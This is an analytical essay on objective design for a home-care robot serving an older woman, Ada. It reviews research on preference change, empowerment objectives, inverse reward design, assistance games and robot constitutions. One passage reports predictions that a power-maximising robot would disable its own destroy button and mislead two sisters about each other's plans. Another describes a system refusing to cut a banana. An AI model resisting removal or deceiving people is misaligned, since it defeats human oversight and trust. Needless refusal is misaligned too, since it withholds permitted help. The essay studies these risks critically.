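| Myopic | Bob as he is now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a theorist if he is one | Unwanted influence with quick rewards, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One version of Bob that the designers pick | Depends on their pick | Somebody has to pick |
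| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob he could become | Leaves him alone | Excessive inaction |

The last objective, unambiguous desirability (UD), is the paper's own proposal. It requires that every version of the person find the AI's behaviour at least as good as doing nothing. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the AI picks one for which no other qualifying policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. This permits some influence, as long as no version of Bob would object to it.

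For Ada, salting the path passes easily, but offering her a walk each morning may not. If Ada in October would rather not be pestered, she can veto the offers, and the robot will leave her in her chair, even though its own steering gave her that preference.

Comparing the robot with inaction has another weakness in Ada's case. The natural-shifts and constrained objectives both limit how the robot changes her wants, but her wants can also adapt to her circumstances without a robot. Suppose the front door is too heavy for her to open by herself, so without the robot she would have given up on the park anyway. The natural-shifts objective would then judge the robot by the wants she would have had after adapting to the door, and the constrained objective would forbid the robot from reviving her interest in going out.

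### Does any objective escape?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives they tested either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious, "suggesting that a straightforward solution to the problems of changing preferences may not exist". They are right to say only "may", because an objective they did not test might avoid both problems. They also used only a handful of small examples, with scores they chose themselves, and they say that readers may disagree with their labels for good and bad outcomes.

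Their stronger argument uses a second story with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana gives the nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Energised Diana gives nudges 100 and being left alone −100. Many people who think the AI should leave Bob alone will think it should nudge Diana. But no formula that uses only the scores and the effects of actions can treat the two cases differently, because these are identical in both. Ada's morning exercises look like Diana's workout, while steering her away from the door looks more like what happens to Bob.

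A designer can object that the model leaves out what separates the two cases. People judge influence partly by how it happens, including whether the AI told the truth and whether the person agreed beforehand. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model cannot directly express a person's preferences about how their own preferences change, and suggest adding them. The AI could then treat Diana differently from Bob if she had asked for nudges on a day when she felt well. I think this weakens the argument from identical numbers but does not remove the difficulty, because a robot could also influence Ada's views about being influenced.

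The paper concludes that designers must choose between systems that help only when no version of the person would object, and so may do very little, and systems that rely on somebody's judgement about which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that the second kind can work tolerably well, because people help one another through changes of heart without a theory to guide them. For example, Ada's Tuesday carer would probably notice her silence about the park and ask her why.

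### A limit on how far the robot may change her

*Constructive Alignment* takes that second approach. Kanwal and Tran hold that people form their preferences partly through interaction, so a robot that lives with Ada cannot avoid shaping hers. They therefore want designers to control that influence. The robot would still pursue its best estimate of Ada's well-being, but only by means that satisfy several conditions.

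One condition, bounded influence, limits how far the robot may move her preferences from where they would have been under some baseline:

gap at time t = distance between her expected preferences with the robot and under the baseline

total of all the gaps ≤ B, and no single gap > δ

Suppose Ada's wish to go out would have stayed at 8 out of 10 without the robot, but the robot lowers it to 7 in the first week and holds it there. The gap is 1 every week, so if B is 30, the robot uses up its allowance after 30 weeks. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula caps the size of the gap. If δ is 2, the robot may lower Ada's wish by 2 points overnight but not by 3 points over a year.

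The formula also doesn't account for whether a change is good for her. If the robot introduces Ada to painting and she loves it, the gap counts against the allowance every week, just as it would if the robot had talked her out of her walks.

Other conditions are supposed to make that distinction. Under epistemic integrity, the robot must not act in ways expected to make the factual beliefs behind Ada's preferences less accurate. This rules out exaggerating the danger of the path, but still allows the robot to mention every real puddle. Under reflective endorsement, Ada should not look back at the end and judge that some readily available alternative would have been better. This condition has the same weakness as the final objective in the table, because Ada may have adapted by the time she looks back. Under the last two conditions, the robot should avoid setting her short-term wants against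 her longer-term values, and should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

Somebody has to set B and δ and choose the baseline and the distance measure. Kanwal and Tran present no experiment and leave all of these choices open, saying that each involves moral commitments as well as facts. In Ada's home, the company that sells the robot may profit if she comes to depend on it, so it should not set the limits alone. Her daughter may prefer an Ada who stays indoors. Ada is the obvious person to ask, but her answer in October may result from the influence that the limits are meant to control. She could set the limits before the robot arrives and review them every few months with someone other than the robot present. That would reduce the problem, but it would also give her earlier self some extra authority.

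The baseline is also hard to choose. Kanwal and Tran suggest that it could be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. For Ada, a good carer is again a better standard than an absent robot. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's preferences already reflect harm, such as discrimination or addiction. They mention research on how unequal power shapes what people want in areas such as work, care and obedience. An older woman whose family has always made her decisions may need more encouragement to go out than a strict limit on influence would allow.

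### Power to pursue whatever she may want

A robot could avoid choosing between what Ada wants in April and what she wants in October by protecting her ability to get whatever she might want. For example, a front door that opens is useful to her in both months.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) develops an objective of this kind. Earlier researchers measured empowerment by how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. Heitzig and Potham wanted a measure with a plainer meaning, based on how many goals a person could attain and how reliably. Their follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), draws on Sen's capability approach and derives most of the formulas from explicit requirements. The version described below is from the follow-up.

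A goal is any set of states that a person might want the world to be in, such as all the states in which Ada is in the park. The robot works with a wide range of possible goals and forms no belief about which of them she has. For each goal g, it estimates C(g), the probability that she would attain it if she had it, with later success counting for a little less. Her power, in bits, is:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

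The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more, and Heitzig and Potham consider 2 a natural choice. Suppose ζ is 2 and Ada has four possible goals, which are to be in bed, in her armchair, in the park or at her friend's. With the front door shut, she is sure to achieve either of the first two but can't achieve the others, so the sum is 2 and her power is 1 bit. If the robot always opens the door when she asks, and she always gets where she is going, the sum is 4 and her power is 2 bits. If it opens the door only half the time, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, and her power is about 1.3 bits.

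None of these figures falls just because Ada stops wanting to go out. The robot gains nothing by talking her out of the idea, and it still has a reason to keep the door working in case she changes her mind.

The robot then combines everybody's power:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I)

The sum runs over all the people affected, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. If ξ is 1 and Ada and her daughter have 1 bit each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so P is 0. If the robot takes away Ada's last choice, she has 0 bits and her term alone is 1. The sum then stays above 1 and P stays negative however much power her daughter gains, so the robot cannot justify the exchange.

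A similar formula combines P over time, giving less weight to the distant future and lower scores to plans under which people's power would fluctuate or be uncertain. The robot maximises the result only softly, so it usually but not always picks the better action. In one version, an action that scores 1 bit higher than another is 2^β times as likely to be chosen, or 32 times if β is 5. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some subtle parts of power, and they fear that full maximisation would drive those parts to bad extremes, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems. Soft maximisation reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, and it means that the robot will sometimes choose an action that it rates as worse for Ada.

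### What such a robot would do

In the 2025 paper's one small experiment, a simulated person wanted to reach a particular square on a grid, but a locked door was in the way. The robot did not know which square she wanted to reach, and treated every open one as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. This is encouraging, since nobody had rewarded it for any of those steps. But the simulated world was very simple, with one person and no way for her to get hurt.

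The other results come from mathematical analysis of simple situations. The robot would limit how many options it offers, because people make more mistakes when choosing from a long menu. The best number of options is roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β now stands for how reliably the person picks what she wants. If β and ζ are both 2, the robot would offer Ada about six outings. It would also ask people to confirm some orders before carrying them out. If Ada gives the wrong order one time in ten and the delay does her little harm, it would ask her to confirm once. It would also make binding promises about how it will respond to her, because she can plan better if she knows what it will do.

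The robot might not open the door on an icy morning. Heitzig and Potham expect it to give people the means to harm themselves only if it thinks they most probably won't. Their formula shows how cautious the robot could be. Say that Ada has 2 bits of power on a normal day, 1 bit on a day when the robot keeps the door shut, and 0 bits for 100 days if she falls. If ξ and the settings for time and uncertainty are all 1, and later days are not discounted, each day adds 2^(−b) to a total, where b is her bits of power that day, and the robot prefers the lower total.

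- Door shut today: ½ + 99 × ¼ = 25.25
- Door open, no fall: 100 × ¼ = 25
- Door open, fall: 100 × 1 = 100

If the chance of a fall is p, the average loss from opening the door is 25 + 75p, which is below 25.25 only when p is less than 1 in 300. The numbers are invented, but the imbalance is realistic, because one morning's outing adds little to Ada's power over three months and a broken hip removes a lot. A robot that protects her long-term freedom may therefore restrict her freedom now by keeping the door closed.

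Some of the predicted behaviour is more troubling. If the robot has a pause button and a button that destroys it, it would usually leave the pause button working and disable the other, because destroying it would permanently remove its help. Ada could switch the robot off for the afternoon but might be unable to get rid of it. In some situations it might also mislead people about one another. If Ada and her sister would each go to a lunch club only if the other was going, the robot could tell each of them that the other had already agreed. Heitzig and Potham reply that such things happen only when they increase people's power overall, so it is not clear that they are undesirable. That reply relies on the measure being right, which is the point in dispute. More usefully, they suggest that designers could penalise the robot for any difference between what people expect each other to do and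 what it predicts they will do.

### The cost of leaving her wants out

The robot has to predict how Ada would act if she had a given goal, even though it does not have to know which goals she has. Suppose she would reach the park nine times in ten, but the robot predicts that she would turn back at the kerb and reach it only three times in ten. With ζ at 2, the park should add 0.81 to her sum, but in the robot's calculation it adds only 0.09. The robot then has little reason to open the door, and if Ada rarely goes out, it gets no evidence that its prediction is wrong. Heitzig and Potham expect that the list of possible goals could come from language models trained on general data, without data about any individual's goals. That would not help the robot predict what Ada does at the kerb, and in their 2026 paper they take the model of behaviour as given. They admit that errors in it could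 lead to "wishful thinking", and they call for independent testing of the whole approach.

Helping one person can reduce another's power. Ada has more power when her daughter comes every evening, but the visits take up the daughter's free time. The formula limits such exchanges by protecting whoever has least, which Heitzig and Potham connect with the idea that everyone has some minimal rights. But the protection depends on ξ and on how many people would gain. Suppose Ada's sister joins the earlier example, so that three people have 1 bit each and the sum is 1.5. If the robot takes away Ada's last choice and this raises the other two to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25. A lower sum means a higher P, so the robot prefers this outcome. With ξ at 2, more than three people would have to gain to outweigh Ada's last choice. How people affect one another's power matters a great deal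 in a family, but the 2026 paper leaves that question for later work.

Ada's power also includes whatever she can do with the robot's help. If the robot fetches everything for her, her measured power may be high even as she loses the ability to manage alone. Heitzig and Potham propose making the robot assume a small chance that it will break down, or even turn against her. It would then have a reason to keep her walking to the shop. But a measure of power is not enough to decide whether the robot may insist on the walk when she doesn't want to go, because the measure doesn't include her preferences.

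The basic objection to using power as a substitute for welfare is that Ada could have every door open to her and still be lonely. Unless the designers choose the list of goals carefully, the measure counts being able to stand in the broom cupboard as much as being able to see her friend. Heitzig and Potham regard the ability to pursue diverse goals as essential for well-being, which is plausible, but that doesn't make it sufficient. Their main defence is that people's actual goals change and are hard to identify, so a robot that tries to serve them may serve the wrong ones. This is a good reason to protect Ada's options, especially from the robot, but a weaker reason to ignore her when she says she misses her friend.

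Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot gradually learns which goals Ada is likely to have and gives those more weight. This would make the robot more helpful, since it would no longer give the broom cupboard as much weight as the park. But it would also bring back the problem of the October silence, because as Ada asks for the park less often, the robot would give it less weight and have less reason to keep the way there open.

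## Objectives that are learned or revised while the robot runs

Most of the robots described so far take their starting objective as final. If the designers left out Ada's company, nothing prompts the robot to check whether they meant to. A robot can instead treat the written objective as evidence of what the designers wanted. It can then keep learning about the objective after it moves in, and people can keep correcting it.

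### The lava that nobody mentioned

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues set out this idea in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) with the example of an engineer, Alice, who is building a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets, and the robot behaves well. After she releases it, the robot comes to lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalize it, and a robot that optimizes the function as written may drive into the lava.

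A robot using inverse reward design works out which true rewards would explain the one Alice wrote. It assumes that she was more likely to write a reward function if it led to good behaviour in her tests:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward that a robot following the written one would earn in the tests)

Here β measures how good the robot assumes Alice is at writing reward functions. On maps without lava, a candidate for the true reward that heavily penalizes lava and one that ignores it give the same best paths. Both explain what Alice wrote equally well, so the robot stays unsure about lava even if it becomes fairly sure about grass.

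The robot then has to choose a plan under this uncertainty. Suppose the designers tested Ada's robot in flats without pets, and her new cat is asleep in the hall. Going through the kitchen scores 0 points, and going down the hall gains 1 point before counting any effect of disturbing the cat. The robot considers three equally likely possibilities: disturbing a cat costs 10 points, makes no difference, or earns 10 points. These average out to zero, so a robot that maximises the average goes down the hall. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot choose the plan with the best worst case. The worst case in the hall is 1 − 10 = −9, so the robot goes through the kitchen.

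"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated maps where lava covered 5 per cent of the ground. A robot using the method reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate signal for each type of ground. In a harder version it had only raw sensor readings, none of which identified lava, and it still did much better than a robot that took the written reward literally. Both robots did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target, which misled the literal robot. The robot using inverse reward design had a harder inference to make because the written reward was no longer a simple weighted sum of its sensor readings.

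In another test, two sensors had agreed about every square on Alice's maps but disagreed about lava. The robot could not tell which sensor mattered, so it went to a target that both recognised. The same caution might help with the reward for answered telephone calls. If calls and time with friends had always risen together in the tests, a cautious robot would prefer plans that increased both to plans that only produced more sales calls.

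But such a robot also avoids good things it has not seen before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and for Ada it could be a new neighbour at the door. They expected the robot would need to ask the designer follow-up questions. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can detect, and that designers' mistakes are random. If a family always overrates safety, the robot would take this consistent bias for a real preference. Because Ada's home keeps changing, it will resemble the test flats less each year, so the robot will have more to avoid or ask about.

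### Writing one objective for each situation

Designers usually adjust a reward function until it works in all their test environments, but a change that improves the robot's behavior in one environment often makes it worse in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let designers write a separate reward function for each environment. A program then treats each function as evidence about a single true reward, using the same reasoning as inverse reward design.

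Thirty people used sliders to set the weights of reward functions for simple maps, and 60 did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Across the two studies, writing a separate function for each environment took 51.4 per cent less time on average than writing a single function for all of them. It also led to 69.8 per cent less regret, which is the true reward lost in new environments compared with the best possible behaviour. In follow-up studies that varied the difficulty and number of environments, the average reductions were smaller, at 25.7 per cent for time and 43.6 per cent for regret.

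The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five features that mattered. When all five were present, the two methods performed about the same. The designers of Ada's robot would therefore gain least on an evening when she feels unsteady, is due a tablet and insists on going out to see her sister, because all four of her factors are involved. Ratner and colleagues also showed participants the path the robot was meant to take, so the studies measured how well people could turn a known answer into numbers. Ada's designers often don't know the right answer.

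Many AI systems now have no handwritten reward function to interpret. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes the conventional method as training on people's approval of a system's outputs, such as thumbs-up ratings. Neth mentions a technique that keeps part of the earlier caution, in which developers use several proxies and check that the system does well on all of them. He points out that all of the proxies can still miss something that nobody can measure.

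### Learning from what Ada does

Inverse reward design treats what a designer wrote as evidence about the objective. An assistance game extends this to anything the person being helped does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The robot starts with a probability for each possible objective and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. Because they share a reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot benefits from learning, without a separate reward for either.

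How the robot interprets Ada's actions matters a great deal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with a block-building task, and their numbers can also be applied to a tea tray. Ada puts one item on the tray and the robot adds another. She wants two cups if her sister is coming, or a cup and a plate if she is alone. The robot assigns a 25 per cent probability to her sister coming.

Suppose Ada puts down a cup. A robot using the standard method assumes that she acts as if it were not there. If she wanted two cups, she would certainly start with a cup, but if she wanted a cup and a plate, she might start with either. The probability that she wants two cups is therefore:

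0.25 × 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × ½) = 0.4

This is below a half, so the robot adds a plate. If Ada puts down a plate first, the robot adds a cup. Whatever Ada does, her sister gets no cup, and this happens whenever the robot starts with a probability below a third. A robot is corrigible if people can correct it, but nothing Ada puts on the tray will correct this robot's mistake.

The remedy is for the robot to assume that Ada chooses with its reaction in mind. If she wanted a plate, she could have shown that by starting with it, so when she starts with a cup, the robot infers that she wants two cups. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result when each goal has at least one action that signals only that goal and the person loses nothing by signalling. Few household tasks are likely to meet both conditions, and the researchers tested the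 method only on the blocks.

Other researchers question these methods because they depend on whether the person means to teach. Ada may put the cup down first out of habit and get a second cup she doesn't need. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot still responds more to what she does, even if its model of her is wrong. This is a good reply if Ada notices the pattern, because she can then get either tray.

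In most assistance games, finding the best strategy takes far too much computation, because the robot has to plan for every belief it might come to hold. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by an exponential factor and does not assume that the human is rational. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people and assistants who interact many times. Its algorithms guarantee, in the long run, about 63 per cent of the reward that the best joint strategy would have earned, and the paper proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. However, the guarantee holds only if the human also follows an algorithm, which Ada is unlikely to do.

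The original definition also treats the human's objective as fixed. When Ada stops asking for the park, the robot can only conclude that it was wrong all along about what she wanted. It cannot represent that her wishes may have changed, or that the robot itself may have changed them.

The problem is harder if the robot also serves Ada's daughter. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that serves several people with different wishes, and points out that they may have reasons to mislead it. If the robot maximises the sum of everyone's rewards, the daughter gains by exaggerating how much she wants her mother to stay indoors. The paper examines how far this incentive shrinks when people have to show their preferences through choices that involve giving something up. The daughter would be less likely to exaggerate if she had to give up an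 evening each time.

### What behaviour cannot show

Even if the robot has watched Ada long enough to predict everything she does, it may still not know what she wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into actions and contains all the person's biases and lapses. Very different pairs of reward function and planner can produce exactly the same behaviour.

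Without reminders, Ada takes her heart tablet on half of all evenings. Each row below fits this record.

| What Ada wants | How she turns wants into actions | What a robot that believed this would do |
|---|---|---|
| To be well | Sensibly, but she forgets | Remind her |
| Whatever she does at each moment | Perfectly | Leave her alone |
| The opposite of whatever she does | By always choosing what she wants least | Stop her doing what she does |
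| Nothing | By habits unconnected to any want | Anything, since it makes no difference |
| To be ill | As in the first row, but aiming at the opposite of what she wants | Hide the tablets |

More observation cannot decide between the rows, because they all predict the same behaviour in every situation. Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits the data, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help either. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce Ada's behaviour, and the three middle rows need hardly anything more. The last row is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses both parts. The sensible explanation probably needs a longer program than the middle ones, because it also has to include when she forgets and how often. Armstrong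 and Mindermann argue for this last point but don't prove it, and all the comparisons assume a reasonable programming language.

The usual solution is to assume that people mostly choose what is better for them, with random errors. This rules out the strange rows, but it leads to wrong conclusions about regular lapses. If Ada takes her tablet on half of all evenings, the standard formula for inferring preferences from choices implies that she doesn't care whether she takes it. Another proposal treats biases as a sensible use of limited thinking time. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this seems extremely difficult in practice and assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution. They are more hopeful about an attempt that starts by assuming random errors and then adjusts the planner to fit systematic ones.

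Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people constantly judge one another's wants and lapses, and often agree. For example, Ada's carer sees a full compartment in the tablet box and concludes that Ada forgot. People must therefore share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they include a view of what counts as reasonable behaviour. They want designers to build these assumptions in.

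A home robot can reasonably assume that Ada usually means what she says. Her words are part of the behaviour it is trying to explain, so without some such assumption they could not help it choose between explanations. With the assumption, the robot can rule out absurd explanations by asking her why she missed the tablet. It may still be unable to tell whether she forgot the tablet or skipped it because it makes her dizzy, since she may falsely say she forgot if she doesn't want a lecture. A reminder helps if she forgot but is a nuisance if she skipped it on purpose.

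### The gaps in a contract

People who write contracts can't foresee everything either. Suppose Ada's contract with a care agency requires a carer to help with meals and medicine on Tuesdays, but doesn't forbid the carer from reading Ada's letters or require her to open a window in a heatwave. Economists call such a contract incomplete. People leave gaps because they overlook things, because some terms are hard to enforce, and because thinking of and drafting every term would cost too much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list similar reasons why objectives for AI are incomplete. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models, for which a complete contract would have to define the right reward for every possible input and output.

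Contracts can work despite these gaps because courts and custom support them. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) stress that courts interpret unclear terms and supply missing ones, while people informally punish those who violate customs, for example by excluding them from valuable relationships. If the carer reads Ada's letters, a court may decide that the contract implied respect for her privacy, and other clients may refuse to have the carer in their homes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that alignment problems cannot be solved "without support from external normative structure".

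Ada's robot would also need something to fill the gaps in its objective. A court could make the manufacturer pay for a harmful gap, but only after the harm. Ada, her daughter or the carer could decide cases as they came up, though the robot would first have to recognise that it had reached a gap. Custom could cover far more, since most gaps are ordinary and a good carer deals with them without asking anyone. But the robot would have to know the customs and have a reason to follow them. A carer follows them partly because she worries about losing her clients' trust, and a robot has no such worry unless its training or its objective supplies one. Penalties for breaking custom would therefore have to fall on the manufacturer, which could then change the robot.

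Like a court interpreting an incomplete text, inverse reward design infers what the writer meant, but its only context is the tests that the designers ran. A court can also consider what people in Ada's position normally expect from a carer.

### Changing the proxy at regular checks

A simpler plan is to let people replace the objective whenever it stops working. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add this to their model of a robot whose objective covers only some of the factors that matter. At regular intervals, the human sees what has happened and keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the robot off.

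Without further assumptions, this achieves nothing. The robot might remove 5 points of company to gain 0.001 points of safety, which would count as progress under the proxy. It could do this as soon as it started, so the human can guard against the worst case only by switching the robot off immediately, and then gains nothing from it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which never wastes resources. It takes away company only when it needs the resources for something in its proxy. The human then lists the most sensitive factors, where extra resources do the most good, so small improvements in the proxy are guaranteed to improve true utility.

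In the earlier example, Ada starts at (3, 3, 6, 6) for safety, medicine, company and say, with sensitivities of 1/6, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/12. Safety and medicine are therefore the right factors to list. As the robot raises them, their sensitivities fall, and once it starts to take resources from company and say, the sensitivities of those two rise. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 1/10. Any further trade makes Ada worse off, so the human should stop the robot here. If the robot has gone past this point, the human can list company and say instead to send it back.

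The guarantee covers only small changes, which limits how far the robot may move between checks, and that distance is its speed multiplied by the time between them. Suppose it adds a tenth of a point a week to both safety and medicine, and the family reviews it every 13 weeks. Safety and medicine are at 4.3 at the first review and 5.6 at the second, and true utility is 19.8 both times. The robot passed through Ada's best state, worth 20, between the reviews, but the totals at the reviews don't show this. If the robot added half a point a week, it would reduce her company and her say to zero before the first review.

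The checks also have to become more frequent as the robot approaches the best state. When safety and medicine are at 4.3, the robot can add about 1.3 points to each before Ada is worse off than she was at 4.3. When they are at 4.9, it can add only 0.2 to each, which takes two weeks.

Even frequent checks may not lead to the best state. Suppose Ada is at (4, 4, 4, 7.2), where her true utility is 19.2, and the proxy can list only two factors. Three factors are tied for the highest sensitivity, so no pair is clearly right and the guarantee no longer holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the human list the most and least sensitive factors and the robot hold all the others constant. If the human lists "safety" and "say", the robot moves both to about 5.8, which raises the total to about 19.7. Repeating this with new pairs brings Ada to her best state. However, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell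 acknowledge that it is hard for the robot to hold constant the factors that its objective leaves out.

Neth objects that the procedure needs information nobody has. To choose the right factors, the human must be able to measure every factor and know how much each contributes to true utility, and people who could do that would hardly need a proxy.

The objection is strong, but it applies less to a choice among known factors. The family could ask Ada what she would like the robot to do with a spare hour each week. If she says it should take her to see her friend, her welfare is probably highly sensitive to company. She only has to pick the most useful option, without scoring any of them. The question doesn't help with factors nobody has thought of, and her answer in October may reflect what she has got used to.

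### Would anyone notice in time?

Neth suggests a weaker rule, which people can follow with only a general sense of whether things are getting better or worse. They give the robot the best proxy they can think of, stop the robot when things get worse, and then try to write a better proxy. This doesn't guarantee that Ada will reach her best state or even gain anything, since her welfare might fall from the first day. But it would prevent the long decline towards having no company and no say.

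Whether her family could follow the rule depends on how fast she declines and how soon it shows. With the robot adding a tenth of a point a week, the example runs as follows:

| Week | Company and say, each | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 18 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 |
| 26 | 4.3 | 19.8 |
| 33 | 3.2 | 19 |
| 37 | 2.3 | 18 |
| 41 | 0 | 14.1 |

For six weeks after the peak, Ada loses less than 0.2 points, which nobody would notice. If her family can detect a one-point drop, they notice in week 33, about four weeks before she is worse off than when the robot arrived. But loneliness may take months to show. If the signs appear eight weeks late, her family notices in week 41, when she has no company and no say left.

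They would also have to work out the cause of any decline. Neth notes that true utility may fall for reasons unrelated to the robot, and that the robot may be helping while something else does more harm. If Ada's mood drops in November, her daughter may wrongly blame the weather and leave the robot on. She may also blame the robot for a decline caused by arthritis and switch it off, even though it was slowing the decline.

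The family would do better to watch the factors that the objective omits. They can easily count visits, and a carer can ask Ada how often the robot talked her out of something. In the example, an efficient robot uses up the spare resources first, so Ada's company and her say in decisions don't fall until about week eight. If the family stopped the robot then, she would have 19.5 points, only half a point below her best. Watching these factors works this well because there were spare resources at the start. Without them, the family would have to stop the robot at once, even though its early trades would have helped her. This method also catches only the losses they know to look for, so they still wouldn't notice losing the neighbour who checks Ada's curtains.

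Noticing that a proxy is failing is not enough if people then hesitate to act. Neth mentions that institutions may have reasons to keep using it, and a tired daughter who has come to rely on the robot in the evenings could have reasons too. He adds that the rule depends on the AI system letting people switch it off, which is not certain.

Switching the robot off also helps less in a real home than in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where every factor stops changing once the robot is off. Ada's knees will keep getting stiffer, and she may have forgotten how to manage without help. If her friends have stopped calling, they won't start again just because the robot is off, so someone will have to ring them.

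## What robots built on language models know about welfare

A family that reviews Ada's robot every few months can correct only what someone notices. Many of the newest robots run on language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Such a robot might notice some of the missing factors itself.

These robots usually have a planner and a controller. The planner is a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes in images. It uses the instruction and images from the robot's cameras to choose the next step. The controller, a vision-language-action model, turns that step into movement. For example, the company announcement *Robot.com Launches R-noid* (2026) describes a model called π0.7 that takes an instruction in ordinary language and a view of the scene and produces the arm and hand movements for packing, picking or folding.

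Suppose Ada asks for soup. The planner breaks this into finding a pan, heating the soup and carrying the bowl to her chair. The text the model learned from includes many mentions of turning off the hob after cooking and of boiling soup scalding people, so nobody has to write a rule for either. This helps with the relevance problem, since the designers no longer have to name every fact the robot should attend to.

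Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, use the term semantic safety for common-sense constraints that are too numerous to list, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove or giving peanuts to a person with a nut allergy. They also recall that in 2009 roboticists dismissed building in Asimov's laws because the laws are "in English – how the heck do you program that?", whereas a designer can now include the English text in the robot's instructions.

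### Robots on sale in late 2026

Ada could order a robot like this today, although it would not do much for her yet. 1X is taking $200 deposits for *NEO*, a humanoid home robot, and its order page lists US deliveries as starting in 2026. The company promises "basic autonomy" at first. For harder chores, an employee can supervise the robot remotely at times the owner has scheduled. The full price is $20,000, or $499 a month, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. SUCCESS's *Home Robots Are Here* reports that NEO completed no task entirely by itself when a Wall Street Journal reporter tested it. According to the same article, another company, UniX AI, has begun delivering a humanoid called Panther, reportedly at a rate of 100 robots a month.

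Other makers are still running trials. In September 2026 Figure said that its humanoids had completed 56 per cent of trials of tidying, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never been in, compared with 9 per cent for a version without Figure's data on human behaviour. The Chinese firm GigaAI planned to put its first 100 SeeLight S1 robots in its employees' homes, according to Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers*.

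The makers' safety claims are mostly about contact and distance. GigaAI's robot is supposed to freeze as soon as it touches a child or a pet. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that its planning model, released in July 2026, halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work only when the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes several layers of imperfect safeguards that together should prevent most accidents. 1X describes a soft knit suit, but according to Failure First's directory entry *1X Technologies*, the company had published no safety white paper by March 2026.

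Stopping near people is sensible in a warehouse. In Ada's flat it would keep the robot from running into her, but a robot that stops whenever she comes close can't offer her its arm on the way to the bathroom.

### Rules written in English

Sermanet and colleagues wanted rules that covered more than contact. They had language models write most of their "constitution", a set of written rules for a robot. Given an ordinary photograph from a home or office, a model proposes a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator makes the change. The model then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with a rule that would prevent the bad ones. A merging step goes through thousands of these rules and keeps only those that add something new and don't conflict with the rest.

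Some of the resulting rules go beyond preventing injury and require the robot to get consent before acting, respect people's privacy, and not assume it knows what a person wants. Ada's daughter could add a rule against speaking to her mother like a patient.

The rules still have exceptions, so Sermanet and colleagues automated the search for them. A model generates a case in which following a rule would be wrong, amends the rule, and repeats the process. For example, Asimov's First Law, taken literally, would stop a robot surgeon from cutting a patient open to save her life, so the amended law refers to minimising harm. After ten rounds, one constitution of 128 rules had grown from about 12,500 characters to 298,000, the length of a short novel. As with McCarthy's rowboat example, someone can always think of another exception.

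Sermanet and colleagues accept that no constitution is perfect and that a robot needs common sense to interpret one. In a live demonstration, their system objected to cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items. They write rules anyway because small, fast models may lack the common sense of large ones, and because people can read and edit a written rule.

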